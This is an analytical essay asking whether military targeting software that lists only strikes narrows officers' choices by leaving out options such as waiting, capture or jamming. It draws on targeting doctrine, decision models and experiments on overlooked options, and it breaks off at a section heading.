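# Targeting software that lists only strikes, and the options it leaves out

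## Choosing a target and choosing whether to strike

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and presents information, targets or recommendations to a person who then decides. Armed forces use such systems for logistics, maintenance and forecasting, and for targeting, which means selecting people, objects or places and matching a military response to them. Some targeting software gives its user a list of things to strike. The user can decline every item, but the screen may omit every non-strike option, meaning any response other than attacking now, such as waiting, observing for longer, capture, a warning, jamming or no action. The question is whether such a display narrows the decision from whether to strike to which target to strike, and what would prevent that.

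The software predates the current interest in artificial intelligence. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces decision-support systems to the 1970s, when developers built them around decision trees. Many developers now train them on large amounts of data instead. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) divides what these systems do into describing (filtering and flagging information), predicting (forecasting where enemy troops will move, for example) and recommending (proposing a course of action or nominating targets). One system may do any or all of these. Nominating a target means putting forward a person, object or place as a candidate for attack. Wood and colleagues consider this more fraught than sorting intelligence because it lets people offload part of the choice of who might die.

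Speed is a large part of the software's appeal. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study of how people respond to automated advice, cites an American corps in which twenty people using the Maven Smart System matched the output of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed over two thousand. The comparison does not measure how often either staff considered leaving a target alone.

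### From detection to damage assessment

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides American targeting into six phases, which can overlap and repeat. Ekelhof's *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018) describes much the same six phases for NATO, drawing on interviews and conversations with over fifty military practitioners.

The cycle starts with a commander's objectives. Analysts study the adversary's forces, supplies and communications, looking for things whose loss or disruption would serve those objectives. They vet each candidate by checking that the intelligence is correct and that the site or person performs the function they had assumed. Staff then validate the candidate by asking whether an attack would fit the commander's objectives, whether the law of armed conflict and the mission's own rules permit it, and what harm it might do to civilians. Ekelhof's list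 of validation questions also includes the consequences of not attacking.

The air, land, maritime or special operations component then nominates the target for a joint list. A board discusses the target, typically with legal and political advisers among its members, and the commander approves, rejects or suspends it, for instance because there is not enough intelligence. Staff match the target with a weapon or a non-lethal means and estimate the harm to nearby civilians. Units plan and carry out the attack. Afterwards, analysts assess what it hit and whether it had the intended effect, and the commander may adjust the objectives in response.

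This is deliberate targeting, and the analysis behind it can take months. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up during operations, usually within the current 24 hours. American forces follow six steps: find, fix (establish the exact position), track, target (choose a means and decide), engage and assess. The Joint Chiefs ask for the same general standards of diligence for dynamic targeting, but accept that staff may know less about the target before the attack. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can carry out all six steps, with a much shorter approval process.

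Militaries can use software at almost any of these points. A ranked list of candidates belongs mainly to the stage when staff develop and prioritise targets. In dynamic targeting, though, an officer may see the list and decide whether to attack within the same few minutes, and what the screen shows seems most likely to matter then.

### Three sites on a screen

Suppose an officer in an operations centre sees a screen listing three sites. Site A has a 0.95 probability of being military, site B 0.90 and site C 0.80. The screen does not list the options of watching A for six more hours, detaining its occupants, jamming its communications or doing nothing.

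If the probabilities are well calibrated, one in twenty sites with A's score is not military. The scores rank the sites by how likely each is to be military, which is useful, but the ranking doesn't show whether to attack any of them now. A would still be at the top of the list even if watching it for six more hours had no drawbacks and would reveal whether a family lives there. Blanchard and Bruun argue that safeguards for decision support must focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard inaccurate outputs. In this example, all three scores could be accurate, and the officer would have nothing to correct.

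A "reject" button beside each site would not let the officer choose to watch A. Pressing it would remove A from the list and leave B and C. If the officer rejected those too, the screen would be empty or fill with the next three candidates. Rejecting all three may amount to doing nothing, but watching A requires someone to propose it, find a drone for it and order it. The click also would not show whether the officer thinks A is civilian or thinks it is military but better left until the evening. A single button merges the several options that the Joint Chiefs give staff for a candidate they have just found: keep looking, pass it to deliberate targeting, discard it, or add it to the list of things that forces must not strike.

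In Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional and simplified account of an attack, software rates a man's likelihood of belonging to the opposing army at seven out of ten, and an analyst has three minutes to confirm or reject the rating. The analyst skips some of the evidence and confirms it. Commanders then send a surveillance drone before anyone recommends a strike. A display that offers only two options may therefore be part of a process that offers more.

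It helps to distinguish four sets of options: those that exist, those the user has authority to take, those the software shows (the displayed set) and those the user weighs (the consideration set). Suppose the officer controls a drone and can order strikes, but the ground troops and the jamming equipment belong to another command. Suppose also that the officer never gets as far as C, but remembers from an earlier mission that watching for longer is possible.

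| Option | Exists | Officer has authority | Displayed | Considered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Strike B | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Strike C | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Watch A for six more hours | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Detain A's occupants | Yes | No | No | No |
| Jam A's communications | Yes | No | No | No |
| Do nothing | Yes | Yes | No | No |

This officer considers an option that the screen does not show and overlooks one that it does, so the options displayed and the options considered can each include something the other lacks. The gaps also have different causes. Listing "detain the occupants" would not give the officer any troops, although it might prompt a call to someone who has them. *Autonomous weapons operationalizing meaningful human control* (2018), published by the International Committee of the Red Cross, examines how much control an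 F-16 pilot has when the task is to bomb a military compound that planners selected beforehand. That pilot flies the aircraft and releases the weapon, but could not make an arrest whatever the cockpit display listed. If the officer has authority to watch A but does not think of it, the display is a more likely cause.

### The claim

The central claim has three steps. People consider an option less often when the screen does not show it, they do not choose options they have not considered, and some of the options they overlook would have been better than the strike they choose.

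*The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026), written by a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, describes workflows in which software determines which options reach a commander before the commander weighs anything. Talbert separates this from automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated output over one's own judgement. A commander with automation bias sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the software recommends. In the workflows Talbert describes, the commander never sees the alternatives. Training people to be sceptical of recommendations therefore does little about options they are never shown.

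Talbert proposes that doctrine specify when software must show competing hypotheses, alternative targets or explicit uncertainty. But the screen with A, B and C already shows alternative targets and a measure of uncertainty, and every option it lists is a strike. The claim about non-strike options is therefore narrower than his, and a system could do much of what he asks without listing a non-strike option. He discusses such options when he turns to press reports on Israel's Lavender system, which he calls politically contested. His other cases fit less well. He grants that the Patriot missile crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 could see the relevant alternatives, and his example from a training exercise concerns a disguised man whom the software failed to track. He offers an officer's argument about a mechanism and documents no decision that a missing option changed.

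*AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, gives a worked example of how software could narrow the options without anyone intending it. An analyst receives a ranked target list, picks a target and asks for strike options. The software pairs available aircraft with suitable munitions. When new intelligence indicates that the target is about to move, the analyst asks for options that use only aircraft already overhead, and the revised plan involves a bigger blast. The people responsible then weigh the greater risk to civilians against the risk that the target escapes. They consider not striking only as a loss. Following the target to its next stop might have avoided both risks, but that option does not come up, and the analyst never asked for it.

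Wood and colleagues also worry that how a recommendation is presented can sway people who still make the whole decision themselves, and they cite psychological research on framing. That research lends the worry some support, but it mostly concerns different descriptions of the same options. Leaving an option out changes the options themselves, so its effect needs separate experiments.

### The rival view

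The opposing view is that trained officers already know they may decline to strike, and that other people have decided whether to use force by the time a list reaches them. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, gave the official version of this view in March 2026, during the American campaign against Iran. In a video that DefenseScoop reported, he said humans would always decide "what to shoot and what not to shoot and when to shoot," wording that also covers a decision to wait.

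Ekelhof's account of NATO practice supports the view. The alliance's governing council decides that military intervention is necessary and approves broad sets of targets before the targeting cycle begins. Staff then consider what would happen if a target were left alone, and the commander can suspend it. On this account, a list of strikes comes after long deliberation about whether to strike, and it would be odd to fault the list for not reopening that question for every entry. The screen is also only one source of options, since lawyers, intelligence officers and other screens may be in the same room.

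How far this answers the claim depends on what the earlier decisions covered. The council's target sets are categories such as ground forces or air defences. Approving a category does not settle whether to hit site A at noon or watch it until six, because that choice depends on facts nobody had at the time of approval. The argument is strongest for deliberate targeting and weakest for a site that sensors picked up an hour ago. Even in planned operations, staff can lose track of the earlier reasoning. Ekelhof quotes a warning in US Air Force doctrine that staff caught up in the daily routine can slide into "blind target servicing", and this can happen even with a paper list.

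Knowing that one may refuse a strike is also different from having an alternative in mind. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. Approval and refusal are both responses to a strike the software lists. Neither Cooper's assurance nor the witnesses' warning establishes which options an officer has in mind when approving or refusing it.

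### What would test each step

Experiments could test whether a display changes what people consider. Researchers would randomly assign officers to a screen with only A, B and C or to one that also lists the non-strike options. They would record what the officers considered and chose, perhaps by having them think aloud or by logging the information they asked for. If trained officers consider watching, capture and restraint equally often with both screens, the claim fails at its first step and redesigning the display would achieve little. Testing civilian volunteers cannot settle this, because the rival view relies on training. *What is Human in Judgment?* makes the right sort of comparison, between the US Military Academy and the general public, but it studies how people treat automated advice they can see.

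The rival view also holds that someone else has already decided whether to use force. Testing this claim requires records such as orders, rules of engagement and the minutes of targeting boards, which could show whether anyone weighed an alternative to striking this site at this time or only approved strikes on sites of its kind.

People do not choose what they have not considered, almost by definition. The exception is when an officer dithers until A empties. The outcome is then the same as if the officer had decided to wait, so a study needs logs that record whether anyone made that decision. Experiments have to measure how much consideration matters. As an invented example, suppose that 80 officers in 100 consider watching A when the screen lists that option and 50 when it does not, and that 30 per cent of those who consider it choose it. Then 24 choose to watch when the option is listed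 and 15 when it is not. This assumes that officers who consider watching only because it is listed are as likely to choose it as those who thought of it unprompted. They may well be less likely to, in which case listing it would have a smaller effect on choices.

The hardest part is establishing whether the neglected options were better. This requires evidence of outcomes and a standard for judging them. The standard has to include the commander's objectives and the law, which requires attackers to call off an attack when it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The Joint Chiefs tell commanders to balance the risks of attacking an urgent target, including the risk to civilians, against the danger of leaving it alone. Watching site A for six more hours might reveal a family, or it might let a rocket crew drive away. Investigations of strikes that killed civilians can supply detailed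 cases in which longer observation would have helped, but they do not collect cases in which delay let a crew escape, and a fair estimate needs both. Once a strike has destroyed site A, nobody can find out what the next six hours would have shown.

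## Formal models of choosing from a limited set

Economists and marketing researchers have built models of how people neglect options, mostly with shoppers in mind. In these models, a person first forms a consideration set, often much smaller than the full range of options, and then picks the best option in it. Someone with sound preferences can therefore still choose badly if the best option is not in the set. Under these models, an officer who strikes site A may have considered watching it instead and rejected that option, or may never have thought of it.

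### Why people leave options out

Hauser and Wernerfelt (1990), in *An Evaluation Cost Model of Consideration Sets*, credit the idea to Howard and Sheth, who in 1969 gave the name "evoked set" to the few brands a buyer treats as real alternatives. Shoppers with more than 30 shampoos to choose from seriously considered a median of four. In an earlier analysis by Hauser, the brands people considered accounted for 78 per cent of what a statistical model could explain about their purchases, and their preferences among those brands accounted for the other 22 per cent.

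Hauser and Wernerfelt's own model explains small sets by the effort of thinking. A person who already has *n* options in mind adds another if

E[max(u₁, …, uₙ, uₙ₊₁)] − E[max(u₁, …, uₙ)] > dₙ₊₁

Here u is what each option turns out to be worth on a given occasion, E is an average over occasions, and d is the value lost by thinking about the extra option. The formula uses the maximum because the person picks the best option on each occasion. Suppose striking is always worth 4, while watching is worth 8 on half of all occasions and minus 2 on the rest. Watching is worth less on average (3), but an officer who considers both and picks the better one gets an average of 6. This is 2 more than always striking, so watching is worth considering if d is less than 2.

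A separate condition covers the effort of finding out about an option. A display could reduce both kinds of effort. If the screen lists "watch A for six hours, drone available", the officer doesn't have to remember the option or call around to find a drone. The model therefore gives a reason to expect the display to have some effect even on trained officers who know they are allowed to wait.

The model also gives a reason to expect the effect to be limited. People in it neglect options they expect to add little, but make the effort to think when the stakes are high. For a list of strikes to do serious damage, officers must underestimate what they would gain by watching, or be so short of time that even a valuable option isn't worth the effort of considering. Neither seems far-fetched in dynamic targeting, but the model doesn't establish either.

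### What a strike reveals about preferences

Economists usually infer preferences from choices. If someone takes y when x is available, they assume that person likes y at least as much as x. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, point out that this inference fails if the person never noticed x. Someone who reads only the first page of search results picks the best item on that page, which may be worse than an item on the second.

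Choices reveal some preferences if the consideration set stays the same whenever an option the person hadn't noticed is removed. This condition is called an attention filter. Suppose someone chooses x, but chooses something else once y is removed. The consideration set must have changed, so the person had noticed y. Since they noticed y and still chose x, they prefer x to y.

Applied to targeting, this method can fail to show whether an officer prefers striking to watching, which is the comparison that matters. Suppose an officer who could strike A, strike B or watch A strikes A, but watches A once B is out of reach. These choices show that the officer noticed B and preferred striking A to striking B, but not whether the officer preferred striking A to watching it. The officer may prefer watching A but have overlooked that option while B was available, or may prefer striking A but have overlooked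 that option once B was out of reach. An officer who strikes A whenever possible reveals even less, because that officer may consider every option or notice only the one chosen. Ordinary choice data mix up what people want with what they perceive, a general point that *Measuring and Modeling Attention* (Caplin, 2016) traces to Block and Marschak in 1960.

### The chance of choosing each option

Manzini and Mariotti (2012), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, make noticing a matter of chance. Each option a has a fixed probability γ(a) of entering the consideration set, whatever else is available. The person ranks the options and takes the best one noticed, so they choose the top option whenever they notice it. They choose the second only if they notice it and miss the top one, and so on down the ranking. Because the model treats noticing each option as an independent event, the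 probabilities multiply:

p(a) = γ(a) × ∏ (1 − γ(b)), taking the product over every available option b that the person prefers to a.

The probability of choosing an option is the probability of noticing it times the probability of missing every better one. Someone who notices none of the options ends up with a default, such as walking out of the shop or running out of time in a game of chess.

In this example, an officer prefers watching A to striking it. The screen lists the strike, which the officer notices with probability 0.95, but not the option to watch, which the officer thinks of with probability 0.30. The second column of results shows what happens if listing the option to watch raises that probability to 0.95.

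| Outcome | Notices watching with probability 0.30 | Notices watching with probability 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Watches A | 30% | 95% |
| Strikes A | 0.95 × 0.70 = 66.5% | 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75% |
| Does neither | 0.05 × 0.70 = 3.5% | 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% |

In the first case, the officer strikes more than twice as often as they watch, even though they prefer to watch. An officer who prefers to strike would do so 95 per cent of the time in both cases. In this model, listing an option reduces strikes only among people who would rather do something else.

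Adding strikes on sites B and C to the list would not change the 30 per cent either, provided the officer ranks them below watching A. A longer list of strikes would do harm only if it made the officer less likely to think of watching, and the model assumes that it doesn't.

The default in the bottom row of the table occurs only when the officer notices none of the alternatives. *Random Attention and Unobserved Reference Alternatives* (2024) interprets the default as abstaining or failing to choose, but it has the same condition. Deciding to leave A alone is different, and a model would need to give that option its own place in the ranking and its own probability of coming to mind.

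### What waiting is worth

So far nothing shows that the officer is right to prefer watching. That depends on payoffs. Let a correct strike be worth 10, a strike on a site that isn't military minus 100, and no action 0. Site A has a 0.95 probability of being military, so striking it now is worth

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5

Suppose that watching would settle what A is, but with a 20 per cent chance that a military target escapes in the meantime. The officer then strikes only if A is military and still there, so waiting is worth

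0.95 × 0.80 × 10 = 7.6

Waiting loses 1.9 because some targets escape, but gains 5 by avoiding mistakes. If the chance of escape is e, waiting is worth 9.5 × (1 − e), which equals the 4.5 from striking now when e is about 53 per cent. Striking now is better when e is higher than that.

With the same payoffs, striking B, which has a probability of 0.90, is worth minus 1, and striking C, at 0.80, is worth minus 12. Both are worse than doing nothing, since a strike breaks even only at a probability of about 0.91. If the chance of escape is again 20 per cent, watching B is worth 7.2 and watching C is worth 6.4. Each of the three strikes on the list is then worth less than watching the same site, which the software does not list as an option.

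These payoffs are invented, and people can reasonably reject them on moral grounds. At minus 100, ten correct strikes make up for one wrong one, and many people would refuse to weigh the death of a family that way. The payoffs also determine the answer. If a wrong strike counted as minus 20, striking A at once would be worth 8.5 and beat waiting. With a 20 per cent chance of escape, waiting is better only if a wrong strike counts as worse than minus 38. The example also assumes that an escape does no harm beyond the lost strike. If a rocket crew that got away did more than about 16 points of harm, striking at once would be better even at minus 100.

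Watching also does not always show whether a site is civilian. Suppose it never makes a military site look civilian, but sometimes fails to reveal that a site is civilian, in which case the officer strikes. Watching A is still the better choice as long as it reveals a civilian site at least 38 per cent of the time.

In *When Is Information Sufficient for Action?*, Atkinson, Kress and Lange (2016) analyse a fuller version of this dilemma. A searcher receives tips about where a target is hiding and can at any time raid the likeliest place or wait for another tip. The model sets one penalty for raiding the wrong place and another for waiting so long that the target carries out an attack. If tips are always right, the searcher should raid when the chance of being wrong, multiplied by the penalty for a wrong raid, is no greater than the chance of an attack before the next tip, multiplied by the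 penalty for an attack. The 53 per cent figure comes from the same kind of comparison.

With two possible hiding places and less reliable tips, the best policy is to raid one once its probability passes a threshold. Better informants raise the threshold, because the next tip is worth more. A more likely or more damaging attack lowers it, sometimes so far that the searcher should raid before receiving any tips.

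With more than two hiding places, the searcher can't use a single probability threshold to decide when to raid. In one example, the searcher should raid a place with a probability of 0.316. In another, the searcher should wait even though the most likely place has a probability of 0.366, because a second place is equally likely and one more tip could change the searcher's choice. Even an exact score for the top site on a list is therefore not enough to decide whether to strike it or wait.

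With these payoffs in the noticing model and a 20 per cent chance of escape, an officer who thinks of watching 30 per cent of the time averages about 5.3 per decision, and one who thinks of it 95 per cent of the time averages 7.4. At a 70 per cent chance of escape, watching is worth only 2.85, and an officer who still prefers it averages 2.9 with the fuller screen instead of 3.8. Whether making an option easier to notice helps or hurts therefore depends on whether a person's preferences are right for the situation.

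### Independent noticing

The assumption that people notice each option independently is questionable. *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) models how noticing one option brings associated options to mind. On that view, an officer who sees watching A listed on the screen might also think of jamming, while one who sees a screen full of strikes might think mostly of more strikes. Experiments can test how much such cues affect what people recall.

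Independence makes little difference for the officer in the table. If the two probabilities stay at 0.95 and 0.30, the officer strikes between 65 and 70 per cent of the time, however often the two events coincide. The bigger worry is that the 0.30 may depend on what else is on the screen. Manzini and Mariotti treat it as fixed and cite research on brands that found weak correlations at most. They also prove that if these probabilities could vary freely with the available options, the model would fit any pattern of choices under any ranking of the options, and so would predict nothing.

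Later models relax the assumption. *A Random Attention Model* (2017), by Cattaneo and colleagues, includes the independent rule as a special case. In the version with a default, adding options never makes the default more likely, so the model cannot describe an officer who does nothing because the list is longer. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) can describe such an officer, because people in that model may miss attributes of an option. In an example with five relevant attributes, each noticed with probability 0.9, people choose the option that is best in every respect only 59 per cent of the time. When they notice attributes less reliably, the default can become the most likely outcome.

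Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues (2018) tested several of these ideas in *Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard?*, using 12,297 choices made by 2,135 people recruited online. The researchers varied the options each person faced and the mental effort needed to understand them. They rejected the independent rule at low and medium effort but not at high effort. A more flexible rule, which attaches weights to whole consideration sets and so lets people notice options together, fitted at every level. The researchers found no statistical support for the idea that longer lists drive people to the default.

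They estimated that 24 per cent of people failed to choose their own best option when effort was high, because they hadn't considered every option. The figure was 17 per cent at medium effort and 4 per cent at low effort. This supports the idea that making options easier to evaluate leads to better choices. But every option was on the screen, so nobody had to think of one that was missing.

### Stable preferences, and dislike that looks like neglect

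These models also assume that attention affects which options people consider, but not how much they like them. Aguiar and colleagues found nothing to contradict this, since under their flexible rule one distribution of preferences could explain choices at all three levels of effort. Eum, Gonzalez and Rangel (2026), in *Attention and range-normalized sequential integration in aversive value-based choices*, start from a well-established result that suggests otherwise: when people choose between desirable things, they tend to choose the one they look at more. If looking more at a prominent strike also makes it seem better, listing the option to watch in small type underneath would achieve less than the table suggests. But leading models of this bias predict something different when every option is bad, as striking and watching may both be for an officer whose target might be a family home.

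People's preferences may also be linked to what they notice. An officer who is reluctant to strike, for example, is probably quicker to think of watching. *A Random Attention and Utility Model* (Kashaev and Aguiar, 2021) extends the theory to populations with different preferences. In this model, the overall spread of preferences must stay the same when the available options change, but people's preferences can be linked to what they consider.

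Even if all the assumptions hold, an analyst cannot tell from choices made from a single set of options whether an officer dislikes an option or overlooks it. The officer in the table watches A 30 per cent of the time, strikes it 66.5 per cent and does neither 3.5 per cent. Another officer, who prefers striking and notices the strike with probability 0.665 and watching with probability 0.896, would produce the same three percentages. Listing watching on the screen would greatly change what the first officer does but would not reduce the second officer's strikes.

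Researchers could tell the two officers apart by taking away the drone, so that neither can watch A. The officer who prefers watching would then strike 95 per cent of the time, while the officer who prefers striking would stay at 66.5 per cent. *Revealed Attentional Interference* (2026) offers a method that can rule out many wrong preference orders from limited data. Records from real operations would still be hard to interpret, because whatever makes a drone unavailable, such as fighting nearby, may also make officers keener to strike. Withdrawing the drone at random during an exercise would avoid that problem.

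## Experiments on options that people are not shown

An officer whose screen lists only strikes has to think, unprompted, of watching the site instead. Researchers can use formal models to work out what follows if the officer thinks of it 30 per cent of the time, but not whether 30 per cent is realistic. Psychologists and marketing researchers have studied similar questions with students, shoppers and managers. Some asked people to list options or objectives, and others tested whether a reminder changed what people chose.

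### Choosing from memory

People often choose among options they remember, as when friends decide where to eat before seeing a menu. In *Recall and Consumer Consideration Sets*, Nedungadi (1990) ran two experiments that made some brands easier to recall, then measured whether people remembered, considered, chose and liked them. Easier recall could change which brand people chose without changing their opinions of the brands.

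People also tend to recognise more options than they can name. *Measuring consideration sets through recall or recognition* (2004) studied 670 households and found larger consideration sets with recognition than with recall. However, some strong brands turned up more often when people answered from memory. Holding fire may be like a strong brand, familiar enough that officers think of it whatever the screen lists. They seem more likely to forget jamming, or calling on another command's ground troops.

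### Listing possible actions

*Research and Theory on Predecision Processes* (Gettys, 1983) describes six years of experiments at the University of Oklahoma, funded by the US Office of Naval Research. In one, students played representatives on a committee dealing with the university's parking shortage. They had unlimited time and wrote down every action they could think of. The researchers pooled the answers, and other people rated how good each action was, with the best scoring 100.

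The typical student listed 11.2 actions, of which about 2.5 scored above 45. The pooled list contained 25 actions that scored above 45. Nearly two thirds of the students suggested a multi-storey car park, an idea the student newspaper was covering heavily at the time. Only 7 per cent suggested improving the local trolley and transit services, the action with the highest score.

In a follow-up, students who could earn up to a dollar for each good action did about as well as students with no such incentive. Students also underestimated how many good actions they had missed, with a median guess of about three when more than 20 remained.

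These numbers probably overstate the problem for targeting. An officer doesn't need 25 alternatives to a strike, and "wait" is easier to think of than most ways of relieving a crowded car park. It is more useful to know how many kinds of action people think of, such as watching a site or bombing it, than how many variations they think of, such as striking B instead of A.

In *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation*, Engelmann and Gettys (1983) asked 12 undergraduates and 12 psychology graduate students how a penniless Canadian student could get by in Oklahoma without permission to work. The researchers had sorted the possible solutions into six broad kinds. On average, the undergraduates thought of 3.2 kinds and the graduate students 5.0.

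The same graduate students had already done well on a problem they knew well, how their department could attract and keep good graduate students, averaging 26 distinct actions each. They did about as well on the Canadian's problem, where they had no special knowledge. They also scored nearly twice as high as the undergraduates on a test of thinking up uses for everyday objects. Engelmann and Gettys therefore suspect that a general talent for producing ideas explains the result, but they leave the effect of expertise unsettled. If they are right, training in targeting may not by itself make officers good at thinking of alternatives.

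Having students discuss the parking problem in pairs didn't help much either. Gettys reports that the pairs did no better than one student alone, while the combined lists of two students who worked separately were better. This is a reason to doubt that colleagues in an operations centre will always suggest the options the software leaves out. But the students in each pair probably knew much the same things, while a military lawyer and a drone pilot know different things.

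### Forgotten objectives

People may also overlook an option because they have forgotten a reason for wanting it. For example, an officer who thinks only of stopping a rocket crew may overlook the option of watching the site to find out who supplies the crew.

In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked business students to list everything that mattered to them in an important personal decision. The students then saw a master list of about 30 objectives, ticked those that were relevant to them and marked the ones they had already written down. Two of the studies asked about the students' choice of business school, which they had already made. The third asked about a summer internship they were choosing at the time, and gave them a week to think about it.

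| Decision | Students | Objectives ticked as relevant | Already on their own list | Recognised only on the master list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business school, full-time students | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Business school, executive students | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

In each study, students left out about half of the objectives that they later called relevant, and many of these were important to them. The executive students ranked their top ten a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. Thirty-five per cent of them had not listed the objective they ranked first. In the internship study, students rated the importance of objectives from 1 to 9, giving an average of 7.4 to those they had listed and 6.8 to those they had missed.

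A long list may make people tick things they wouldn't otherwise care about. Bond and colleagues added an objective, mentoring other employees, to the internship ratings, and it averaged only 2.9. The low rating shows that the students were paying attention, but it doesn't rule out suggestion, because the students had ticked the missed objectives as relevant and had never ticked this one.

One of the researchers, Keeney, also interviewed 12 executives at Seagate, a maker of disk drives, about what its new software company should achieve. Keeney asked about customers, shareholders and other groups in turn, and the executives could revise their answers afterwards. On average, each executive named 36 per cent of the combined list, although they later agreed that the whole list represented what the company wanted. Bond and colleagues concede that they have no direct evidence that forgetting objectives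 led to worse decisions.

People may not need a complete list to help them remember. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) tested several kinds of prompt in three later experiments, reported in *Improving the generation of decision objectives*. People listed more objectives, of similar quality, when they saw category names or when the researchers warned them that important objectives were missing and challenged them to do better. Other prompts, including sample objectives, helped less.

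### What else the money could buy

None of these listing studies shows that a prompt changes what people choose. Experiments on opportunity cost, what a person gives up by choosing one thing over another, test this more directly.

In *Opportunity Cost Neglect* (2009), Frederick, Novemsky and colleagues asked 150 students to imagine that they could buy a film on DVD for $14.99. Some students saw the option to decline worded as "Not buy this entertaining video", while others saw it worded as keeping the $14.99 for other purchases. The two options mean the same thing, but 75 per cent of the first group were willing to buy the film, compared with 55 per cent of the second.

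The first wording is like a bare "reject" button on a targeting screen, and the second is like a button labelled "keep watching". The comparison is imperfect because unspent money can always be used for something else, while an officer who decides against a strike may not have a drone available.

In another experiment, Frederick and colleagues asked 196 people online to imagine choosing between a $399 iPod, a $299 iPod and neither. For about half of them, the description of the cheaper iPod ended with "leaving you $100 in cash". Among those who chose an iPod, 73 per cent of the people who saw this reminder chose the cheaper one, compared with 37 per cent of those who didn't. But 51 people in each group chose neither, so the reminder changed which iPod people chose without changing whether they chose one. Adding information about each strike to a targeting screen might similarly move officers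 from one strike to another without leading more of them to hold fire.

The effect also appeared when the researchers used real money and real mugs, and it persisted when people thought carefully about their choice. In an experiment with 235 Yale students, some listed the advantages and disadvantages of two stereos before choosing. Among those who made lists, 70 per cent chose the cheaper stereo when they were not reminded that it would leave them $300, and 86 per cent chose it when they were.

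The students' notes also give a rough measure of how often people think of options they are not shown. Only 13 per cent mentioned other things they could buy when they had no reminder, compared with 30 per cent when they had one. Most students who chose the cheaper stereo therefore wrote nothing about other purchases. The evidence that such thoughts explained the change in choices was borderline, so the reminder may have worked partly by drawing attention to the price. A separate experiment with business students counts against the simplest version of that explanation, because describing the more expensive stereo as costing "$300 more" did not make them more likely to choose the cheaper one.

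Later research suggests that the original experiments exaggerated the effect. Maguire, Persson and Tinghög (2023), in *Opportunity cost neglect*, combined 39 experiments with 14,005 observations. The average effect (Cohen's d) was 0.22, compared with 0.45 to 0.85 in the original paper. They also found signs that studies with null or contrary results had gone unpublished. When they left out the original experiments, those signs were no longer statistically significant and the average effect fell to 0.16. An effect of that size would reduce purchases of the DVD from 75 per cent to about 69 per cent.

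Opportunity-cost neglect also appears when people decide on behalf of others. Persson and Tinghög (2020), in *Opportunity cost neglect in public policy*, studied 957 members of the Swedish public and international experts on health care priorities. Participants were six to ten percentage points less likely to invest in a public health programme when reminded that the money could go to other programmes. Maguire and colleagues found too few studies to test whether expertise reduces the effect.

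If listing the option to watch site A had a similar effect, it would change perhaps six to ten decisions in a hundred, far fewer than the 65 in the noticing model's example. The effect could be larger on a targeting screen, though, because the screen would name an alternative much more specific than "other purchases" and could show that a drone was ready.

### Organisations that consider one proposal

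Paul Nutt, a management researcher, spent decades collecting real decisions from companies, hospitals and public agencies. Chip and Dan Heath describe some of this work in their popular book *Decisive* (2013). In a set of 168 decisions, only 29 per cent of the teams considered more than one alternative. Decisions about whether to adopt a single proposal failed 52 per cent of the time, while those with at least two alternatives failed 32 per cent of the time.

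These figures can't establish that considering more alternatives prevents failure, because nobody assigned the number of alternatives at random. A crisis or a domineering chief executive could shorten the search and also cause the failure. Some problems may be so hard that managers find only one possible solution, which fails because the problem is hard. And managers who know how a decision turned out may remember the process differently.

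Counting alternatives also fails to distinguish a list of three strikes from a list that includes waiting.

### Experts who take the first workable option

The strongest contrary evidence comes from people with long experience. In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues interviewed 26 fireground commanders about difficult incidents and examined 156 decisions they had made. In about four fifths of these, the commanders did not compare options. They recognised the kind of situation, and a typical response came to mind. They imagined carrying it out, adjusted it if they foresaw a problem and moved on to another only if they couldn't make the first one work. Klein called this recognition-primed decision-making. He and other colleagues later described much the same process among US naval officers dealing with possible air threats.

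If this is how experts work, the number of options a person can list is a poor measure of how well they will decide, because a commander who thinks of one good action is better off than a student who thinks of a dozen mediocre ones. But interviews record only what commanders remember considering, so they can't show whether an action that never occurred to them would have been better.

Experiments in chess and sport partly fill that gap, because other experts can judge the options a player didn't choose. Klein and colleagues (1995) asked 16 chess players to think aloud about positions and found that the first moves they considered were much better than random legal moves. In *Take the First* (2003), Johnson and Raab showed 85 handball players video scenes that froze at a critical moment. The first options players thought of tended to be better than later ones, and players who thought of more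 options tended to make worse choices. A screen that made officers work through every possible option could therefore do harm.

But neither game is a good test of declining to act, because a chess player has to move and handball referees penalise a team that keeps the ball without trying to attack. Firefighting is a better test, and there experience can evidently bring withdrawal to mind as quickly as attack. In *Sources of Power* (1998), Klein describes a lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on what seemed to be a kitchen fire. The fire didn't respond as expected and the room was too hot, so the lieutenant ordered everyone out. The floor then collapsed, because the main fire was in the basement.

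Whether it does so for an officer looking at site A depends on what that officer has been able to learn. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) argue that intuition becomes reliable when a situation contains regular cues and people can learn from timely feedback. A fire commander who pulls back can see what the fire does next. A drone crew that watches a compound for weeks may also find out whether waiting was wise. An officer who rejects a site and moves on to the next one may never learn what the first site was. Years of using such a list could make an officer quick at judging strikes without teaching them when to wait.

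### When software supplies the first option

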